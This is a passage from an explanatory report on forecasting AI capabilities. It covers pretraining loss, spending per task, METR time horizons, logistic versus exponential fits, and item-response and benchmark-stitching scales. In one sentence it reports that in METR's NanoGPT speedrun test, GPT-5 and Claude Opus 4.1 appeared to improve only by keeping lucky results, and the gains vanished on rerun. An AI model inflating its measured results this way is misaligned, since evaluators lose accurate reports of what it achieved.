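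Such a break can move a forecast by years. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the midpoint of that range, would take 3.2 years at the old rate and just over five months at the new one.

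The break is also awkward for any projection that assumes steady growth in compute and steady algorithmic progress. Under a standard scaling law, the loss above its floor is proportional to a small negative power of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. At any given loss, the speed of the fall is then proportional to the logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor *G*. A fall seven times faster therefore requires

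*G*(new) = *G*(old)⁷.

If effective compute had been growing 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it would now have to grow about 4.6 billion-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be 17-fold a year, which is plausible. So either OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually slowly before 2026 or the scaling law doesn't fit these data.

The forum user gw (2026) gives independent support for a slow start, arguing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep segment is catching up, and extending it would be a mistake. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model with a loss of about 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate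 and a quarter of the new one.

Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

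Pretraining loss, even if measured perfectly, would miss much of what makes models capable. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while capabilities rose substantially. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss.

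Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on web text. This suggests that an axis based on pretraining alone misses around half of the progress, though the result may not carry over to closed models.

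The loss can mislead in the other direction too. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indices let models use tokens freely. A forecaster who had converted OpenAI's loss directly into capability would have predicted near-stagnation up to 2025 and then a leap in 2026, neither of which appears in the indices.

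### Spending per task

The horizontal axis can also be spending, since using more tokens costs money. Each model then has a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single point. Suppose a model solves 45% of a hacking suite at $100 per task and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in spending. It would reach 80% at about $21,500 per task. If its successor scores 20 points higher at every budget, it would reach 80% at $1,000. On a date chart that fixes the budget at $100, the two models score 45% and 65%, so it seems that no model has reached the 80% threshold yet, even though a wealthy attacker could already have reached it with the older model.

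METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 survey of ways to compare agents as spending rises. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to make quick gains and then run out of ideas, so the human becomes better value once spending exceeds that budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 means that by the time the agent had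 spent $3,000, it had cut training time by 3,000 / 2,500 = 1.2%, or about one second.

The test did separate model generations. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the models had been keeping lucky results. The same problem inflates record scores on benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

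A handful of agents on one problem can't support a trend line, and the human side of the comparison is rough, since METR checked its two interviews only against estimates by a language model. Experiments, rather than the agents' own tokens, made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was inefficient. The measure also has an end point, because an agent that is better value than a human at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon. Token prices change as well, so a series in dollars should also record the number of tokens.

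### Matching the axis to the question

Release date is the best default for forecasting when a released model will cross a threshold, because the data are complete and it reflects sources of progress that nobody can measure separately. Training compute is better for questions about inputs, such as what a training run of a given size could achieve, and spending is better for questions about who could afford an attack.

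| Question | Axis | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| When will a released model cross the threshold? | Release date | Check whether developers are holding models back for longer |
| What could a training run of a given size achieve? | Training compute | Refit often and allow for better algorithms |
| How strong will one developer's next model be after pretraining? | Pretraining loss | Keep to one developer and one test sample |
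| What could someone with a given budget do? | Spending per task | Score each model at several budgets |

When a date forecast is important, forecasters can use training compute to check it. Suppose the date trend reaches the threshold in two years, while a curve fitted to current models puts the threshold at 100 times today's largest training run. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will be 16 times bigger by then. Better algorithms and post-training would have to provide the remaining factor of 6.25, or 2.5-fold a year. If the forecaster thinks that rate is too high, the forecast date is probably too early.

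## Fitting straight lines and S-curves to percentage scores

After choosing comparable scores and a horizontal axis, a forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve. Different shapes can fit the same early scores but give dates years apart for reaching a given score, because each shape implies a different path for later scores.

### Three formulas

Let *y* be the score and *t* the time in months.

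| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | The score gains the same number of points every month |
| Exponential | *y* = *a*e^(*bt*) | The score grows by the same percentage every month and doubles every ln 2 / *b* months |
| Logistic | *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))) | Growth slows as the score approaches a ceiling *L* |

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. Its slope at any moment is

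d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*).

While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. The curve is steepest at *t*₀, its inflection point, and then flattens in a mirror image of its first half, so the ceiling is exactly twice the score at the inflection point. This symmetry comes from the formula rather than from anything about AI. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling, so its ceiling is 2.7 times the score there.

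Lines and exponentials eventually rise above 100%, so they can fit percentage scores only for a while. A line is a fair approximation in the middle of an S-curve. If a forecaster extends the steepest part of a logistic as a straight line, the line reaches the ceiling when the logistic is at only 88% of it.

All six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) use an S-curve. Two fit an S-curve directly to benchmark scores, plotted against release date or the logarithm of training compute. The other four first fit a straight line to a general measure of capability, such as a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

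### Three early scores

Suppose three frontier models, released six months apart, score 2%, 4% and 8% on a suite of 40 tasks, with each score averaged over several runs. A forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 50%. If *t* is the number of months since the third release, the models were released at *t* = −12, −6 and 0.

The best-fitting straight line (by least squares) rises by 0.5 percentage points a month and is at 7.67% at the third release. It reaches 50% (50 − 7.67) / 0.5 ≈ 85 months after that release.

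The scores double every six months, so an exponential passes through all three exactly. It reaches 50% after 6 × log₂(50 / 8) ≈ 16 months.

The easiest way to fit a logistic with a ceiling of 100% is to convert each pass rate *p* to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale. The three logits are −3.89, −3.18 and −2.44. A line fitted to them rises by 0.121 a month and reaches −2.45 at the third release. A score of 50% has a logit of zero, so the line reaches 50% after another 2.45 / 0.121 = 20 months.

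A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% can be fitted the same way, using ln(*p* / (0.5 − *p*)) in place of the logit. The fitted curve gives 1.98%, 4.06% and 7.95% at the three releases, all within 0.1 percentage points of the scores.

| Curve | Fitted scores at the three releases | Months until 50% | Score 12 months later | Score 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7%, 4.7%, 7.7% | 85 | 14% | 20% |
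| Exponential | 2.0%, 4.0%, 8.0% | 16 | 32% | 128% (impossible) |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 2.0%, 4.0%, 8.0% | 20 | 27% | 61% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 2.0%, 4.1%, 7.9% | Never | 23% | 40% |

None of these curves misses a score by as much as one point. The sampling error of the last score is far larger:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 40) = 4.3 percentage points.

This treats the 40 tasks as a sample of all the similar tasks the suite could have contained, and assumes that the model either always or never solves a given task. More runs on the same 40 tasks would not reduce it.

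The ceiling is hopelessly sensitive to an error of that size. Hold the first two scores at exactly 2% and 4% and call the third *y*. For *y* between 4 and 8, exactly one logistic curve passes through all three points, and some algebra gives its ceiling as

*L* = 16 / (8 − *y*).

If the third score is 7.84%, the fitted ceiling is 100%. It drops to 50% if the score is 7.68% and to 16% if the score is 7%. At 8%, the curve is an exponential with no ceiling. A difference of 0.16 percentage points in the third score therefore moves the ceiling from 50% to 100%, and the standard error of that score is more than four points. The inflection point is equally uncertain. It falls 20 months after the third release if the ceiling is 100% and 13 months after it if the ceiling is 50%.

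### Once scores pass the middle

Later releases separate the curves slowly. Six months after the third model, the two logistic curves predict 15% and 14%. After a year they are four points apart, but the standard error has grown to about seven points. After two years they predict 61% and 40%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. By then the higher curve has passed its midpoint and the lower one is visibly flattening.

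The ceiling also becomes much easier to estimate. Suppose three models a year apart score 27%, 61% and 87%. The logistic curve through those points has a ceiling of 100%. Lowering the last score by one point moves the ceiling to 98%, and lowering it by five points, about one standard error, moves it to 90%. In the early series, lowering the last score by one point moved the ceiling from infinity to 16%.

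The scores needed to estimate an S-curve's ceiling arrive after models have reached 50%, so they are little help to someone who wanted advance warning of that score.

### An S-curve through METR's time horizons

Unlike pass rates, METR's time horizons have no built-in maximum, so the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to them must be estimated from the trend alone. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve against release date to METR's 50% horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that AI capabilities might plateau soon.

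Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as it probably is given the size of the errors, the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Much of that advantage comes from how they fitted and judged the curves. They fitted the logistic by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR's exponential minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. They then compared the two curves by their errors in the horizon itself, measured in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 13.7² ≈ 188 to the total squared error. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and overestimating it by a factor of two would add only about 0.001. The last few models therefore determine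 the logistic curve almost entirely. When errors are measured in logarithms, an error by a factor of two counts equally in any year.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a mechanism behind it. They split capability into a base model and a separate technology, reasoning, which developers add by training a model to work through a problem before answering. The horizon is

*h* = *γ*₁ × *B*(*t*) × (1 + *γ*₂ × *R*(*t*)),

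where *B* is base capability, *R* is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and the two constants *γ* set their contributions. Both *B* and *R* are logistic curves. The terms multiply because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. On this account, base models improved exponentially and then levelled off, and reasoning kept the total growing. The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

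Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. With *k* curves, the product at first grows like e^(*kt*). Each time one of the curves passes its inflection point, the growth rate drops by about one, until growth stops. The combined progress from a series of separate technologies can therefore look like one long exponential.

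In the theorem, though, the growth rate can only fall, while the growth of METR's time horizons has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The fitted model can reproduce an acceleration because its formula adds a term for reasoning, through the "1 +". The theorem leaves that term out, so it gives the fitted model less support than it seems to.

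The two-part model has a squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's model, but it uses six parameters where METR uses two. A version with exponentials in place of the logistic curves has an error of 2,875, even though it becomes METR's plain exponential when *γ*₂ is zero and so could have done at least as well as 340 if fitted to minimize this error. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted both two-part versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The errors therefore reflect differences in fitting method as well as curve shape, which makes them weak evidence for any of the curves.

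The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. It calls the error comparison unfair and notes that every curve is judged on the same models used to fit it. It also says that multiplying the base and reasoning components still needs validating, and that these two components leave out other sources of progress, such as better data. Its stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it treats continued exponential growth as plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

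### The implied plateau

The single logistic curve has a ceiling of twice its value on 6 June 2025, which makes its prediction testable. The nearest record-setting models were OpenAI's o3, from April, and xAI's Grok 4, from July. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling those gives a predicted plateau of about 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

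Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was arguably above the plateau already. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in January, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so that estimate alone can't show whether the model was above the plateau. METR also changed its task suite that month, which complicates the comparison because the change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Raising a 3.5-hour plateau by the same proportion gives about 5.4 hours, which is above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

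Later models exceeded even the adjusted figure. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same month as Ge and colleagues' paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a work week. The logistic forecast was wrong by roughly a factor of seven within ten months.

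The two-part model lasted longer but probably failed too. If base capability has levelled off, reasoning can at most double the total after its own inflection point. Starting from GPT-5's level, a seven-month doubling time gives about 6.7 hours in July 2026, when the two-part projection and METR's exponential were still close. The plateau would then be below about 14 hours, a third of a 40-hour week. These figures are rough, and METR has changed its tasks again since, but the gap is large.

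### METR's case against logistic fits

Ge and colleagues write that METR had fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), does not report this result. In the appendix, METR writes that a two-parameter exponential explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, and that with only 11 frontier models, a more complicated curve would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. METR also notes that the start of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential. Without evidence of levelling off, it considered it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come, or how long it would last.

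METR makes the same point more briefly on its website, saying that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The formula *L* = 16 / (8 − *y*) is an example. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit, which isn't quite right, because a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits almost as well as an exponential. The problem is that the data don't determine how high the ceiling should be.

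So METR and its critics agree that the horizons alone can't rule out a plateau. They disagree about which curve should be the default.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum analysis, shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. It fits four curves to METR's task results, and all four match the existing data about equally well. The exponential reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, a curve with accelerating growth reaches it in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never reaches it. A commenter objected that the analysis left out older models, which should favour the exponential or something close to it. The author refitted the curves with those models included, and all four still matched the data about equally well.

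Even the apparent shape of past progress depends on the unit used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to study how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

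METR's original paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a time horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024, so frontier models left the easy stretch at about that time. If skill had kept improving at a constant rate, the horizon should then have grown more slowly. It didn't, so progress measured in difficulty has probably accelerated. The same models' progress can therefore look like an S-curve when plotted in hours, a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and an upward-bending curve in difficulty.

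### Knowing that growth must end

The general argument for S-curves is that nothing grows exponentially forever. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepted this but argued that it doesn't show when growth will end. Forecasters have often placed the bend at the time of their own analysis. Official projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and solar power projections repeatedly showed installations leveling off, but both trends continued. Alexander's leading example is Ge and colleagues' curve, which the next model released far exceeded.

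Understanding the process is the best way to date the bend, according to Alexander. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and an engineer can calculate the top speed of a type of jet engine. When the process is a mystery, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a probability of

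*s* / (*T* + *s*)

of ending within the next *s* years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives *T* = 7, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The result depends mostly on the choice of starting date. Alexander also says that *T* should be measured from the trend's last change of shape. METR's horizons changed pace around 2024, which makes *T* about 2 and the chance of another change within two years 50%. That change could also be a further acceleration. Lindy's law gives a reason to doubt that the curve will bend right now, but it is too imprecise to predict when it will.

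*METR Time Horizons* comes closer to what Alexander asks for. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of developers' compute spending. Developers can increase that spending very quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. Other people can check this reasoning against spending data before any slowdown appears. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

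### Fitting a percentage series in practice

A forecaster can set the ceiling for a percentage score by auditing the tasks instead of estimating it from the trend. Experts check every task that no model has solved for broken files, ambiguous instructions and graders that reject correct answers. If they find that two of the benchmark's 40 tasks are faulty, the ceiling is 95%. In the three-model example, using this ceiling moves the forecast date for reaching 50% by less than two weeks, though it would matter far more for a threshold near the ceiling. Models could still stall below the ceiling for other reasons, but the audit avoids estimating a ceiling from noise.

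With the ceiling *L* fixed, the forecaster fits a straight line to ln(*p* / (*L* − *p*)), which is the ordinary logit when *L* is 1. Every prediction then falls between zero and *L*. On a multiple-choice suite, the forecaster should first subtract the score expected from guessing.

The logit scale exaggerates small differences between low scores, so the points need weights. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error of the logit is approximately

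1 / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, the error is 1.13 for the first model, 0.81 for the second and 0.58 for the third. The usual weight is one over the square of the error, so the third model counts nearly four times as much as the first.

If the first model had scored 1% instead of 2%, a difference of less than half a task, an unweighted fit would move the date for 50% from 20 months to 13, and a weighted fit would move it to 15. Weighting therefore reduces the seven-month shift by only two months. At such low scores the formula for the error is also crude, and the logit of 0% is undefined. Logistic regression on the numbers of tasks solved and failed avoids both problems. Here *n* should be the number of tasks, not runs, because ten attempts at one task are not ten independent tasks.

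Since the choice of curve is still a judgment, the forecast should include several curves and the scores each predicts for the next few releases. In the example, the exponential and the two logistic curves all predict between 14% and 16% for a model released six months after the third, so that model's score will not help choose between them. For a model released a year later, the exponential predicts 64% and the logistic curves predict 43% and 32%. A score near 40% would be strong evidence against the exponential, but either logistic curve's ceiling would still be possible.

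## Converting pass rates to an ability scale with no ceiling

Forecasters can avoid the ceiling on percentage scores by converting them to an ability scale. They estimate each model's ability from its pass rates and the difficulty of the tasks, so a trend can continue after any one suite saturates.

### What ten percentage points are worth

Raising the pass rate from 50% to 60% cuts the failure rate by a fifth, from 50% to 40%. Raising it from 89% to 99% is also a ten-point gain, but it cuts the failure rate by a factor of 11, from 11% to 1%. The logit reflects this difference because it is the logarithm of the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*).

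| Rise in pass rate | Odds of success | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 8.1 to 99 | 2.09 to 4.60 | 2.50 |

On this scale the higher rise is about six times as large.

At 0% and 100% the logit is infinite. A common repair adds half a success and half a failure to the results. For *s* successes on *n* tasks, this gives

ln((*s* + 0.5) / (*n* − *s* + 0.5)).

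With this correction, Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on 35 Cybench tasks becomes 4.26. A perfect score on 400 equally easy tasks would become 6.69. The higher figure would come mostly from the larger number of tasks, so the corrected score doesn't measure how capable the model is.

The logit also does not adjust for difficulty, so a model that solves 60% of an easy suite gets the same value as one that solves 60% of a hard suite.

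### Item response theory

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. In the version most common in AI research, the probability that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the task's slope, also called its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The slope determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises. One unit above the difficulty, the chance is 62% if the slope is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

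This method can compare models that took different tests. For example, model A solves two of three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a slope of 1. When the slopes are equal, the best estimate of *θ* is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. At *θ* = 0.8, A's chances of solving the three tasks are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0, so A's estimated ability is 0.8. Model B solves two of three harder tasks, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 and the same slope. The same calculation puts B's ability at 2.8, although both models have a pass rate of 67%.

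In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The results of models that attempted both sets of tasks determine how far apart the sets are. Without these models, the two-unit gap between A and B could have been any size.

Perfect scores are still a problem. If A had solved all three tasks, the estimate of *θ* would have been infinite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) deals with this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That assumption would give A an ability of 0.93, but this estimate would change with the assumed bell curve. Only harder tasks can show how able the model is.

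An ability estimate is more precise when the tasks have high slopes and difficulties close to the model's ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) quantifies this with a standard measure called the test information. For the formula above, the test information is the sum of *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) over all tasks, and the standard error of *θ* is approximately one over its square root. With 40 tasks of slope 1, the standard error is 0.32 if the model has a 50% chance on each task and 1.6 if it has a 99% chance.

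A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct, and rejected it on all eight. Slopes differed by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. When the researchers estimated each slope separately, the fit was usually unstable unless they discouraged extreme values. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many tasks with low slopes had wrong answers in the answer key, so slopes can also help with auditing.

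Multiple-choice tests need one more parameter. The formula in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *c* is the chance that a model with almost no ability gets the answer right. With four options and random guessing, *c* is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success.

### Stitching whole suites together

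Item response theory needs the result of every task, and developers usually publish only averages. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treats a whole suite as if it were one task:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the suite's difficulty and *α* is the suite's slope, which depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the score is very sensitive to capability, but only over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

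Models tested on more than one suite link the suites. If a model scores 88% on an old suite and 12% on a new one, and both suites have a slope of 4, its capability is 0.5 units above the old suite's difficulty and 0.5 units below the new suite's. The new suite is therefore one unit harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new suite is half a unit more capable than the earlier model, even if nobody ran it on the old suite.

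The researchers fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* would not change the predictions, so they set the difficulty of the common-sense test WinoGrande to 0. Multiplying every *C* and *D* by a constant and dividing every *α* by it would not change them either, so they set WinoGrande's slope to 1.

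On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Repeating the fit 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks changed this rate little, giving a median of 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Including the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42.

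They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for the benchmarks they report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, or less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### A forecast on the ability scale

A model with *C* = 2.65 has an expected score of σ(4 × (2.65 − 3.2)) = σ(−2.2), or 10%, on a benchmark with *D* = 3.2 and *α* = 4. A frontier model will reach 50% when *C* equals *D*, which requires 0.55 more units, or one year at the trend rate.

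A score of 80% has a logit of ln 4 = 1.39, so *C* has to exceed *D* by 1.39 / 4 = 0.35 units. That takes another 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.63 years. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the rate of progress is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which puts the total wait for 80% between 1.3 and 2.0 years. This range doesn't include uncertainty about *D* or *α*.

For a new, very hard benchmark, that missing uncertainty can be larger than all other uncertainty. If the same model scores 2% on one, the logit is −3.89, and many combinations of slope and difficulty fit that score.

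| Slope *α* | Difficulty *D* that fits a 2% score | Wait until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.60 | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 3.62 | 1.8 years |
| 6 | 3.30 | 1.2 years |

A score of 50% would have put *D* at 2.65 whatever the slope. More low scores hardly help, because Claude Opus 4, at 2.26 on the scale, would score 0.9% if the slope were 2 and 0.4% if it were 4, a difference too small to detect with 40 tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. If so, the forecast dates for those benchmarks are too late, which is more dangerous in a warning than being too early.

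The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an updated version of this scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units is about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

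The current statistical model also weights errors differently from the original least-squares fit, which counted a two-point miss equally anywhere in the range. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected scatter of a score around its prediction *μ* is proportional to √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), so it is a fifth as large at 99% as at 50%. A two-point miss therefore counts for much more near the ends of the range than in the middle.

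### Human time as the measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon uses the same S-curve, but METR measures the difficulty of each task instead of estimating it from the models' results. The difficulty is the logarithm of the time *t* that a human expert needs. For a model with a 50% horizon of *h*, the probability of success is

*P* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* is the slope. METR fits one such curve to each model's results and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

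Setting *P* to 0.8 makes (*t* / *h*)^*β* equal to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). With a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, the slope makes a large difference:

| Slope *β* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 2 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

The last column helps explain why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

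The slope can also reverse a ranking. A model with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. At 50% reliability, it ranks below a model with a 120-minute horizon and a slope of 1, but at 80% it ranks above that model. If the slope stays the same from one generation to the next, both horizons double at the same rate, and METR finds that the two trends are very similar. A forecaster who needs a date for 80% reliability is still better off fitting the 80% horizons directly, because a rising slope would make them grow faster than the 50% horizons.

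For most tasks, METR calculates *t* as the geometric mean of the times of the experts who succeeded. Two experts who took one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. If every time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be as well, but the doubling time would not change.

| | Item response theory | Stitching model | Time horizon |
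|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Result of every task | One score per suite | Result of every task, plus human times |
| Difficulty | Estimated for each task | Estimated for each suite | Measured in human time |
| Slope | One per task | One per suite | One per model |
| Unit of ability | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Minutes or hours |

The capability scale and the time horizon agree fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts one to the other with

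*h* = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes,

which explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks mostly do worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. For GPT-5 the formula gives 181 minutes, about a third more than METR's original estimate of 137.

At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6 a year and doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four. Newer comparisons are less independent because the ECI's 59 benchmarks now include METR's time horizons.

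### When one number hides a dangerous skill

A single ability number ranks models in the same order on every task. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that adding a slope for each task doesn't remove this restriction. Such a scale could not represent a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking, so a forecaster who relied on it could miss a danger.

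There is clear evidence that models specialise. In the stitching paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a software engineering benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on one that uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Models with nearly the same index can also differ within one subject. In data Epoch AI published for interpreting the index, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini all have an index of about 144 at their high reasoning settings, but scored 10%, 17% and 20% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

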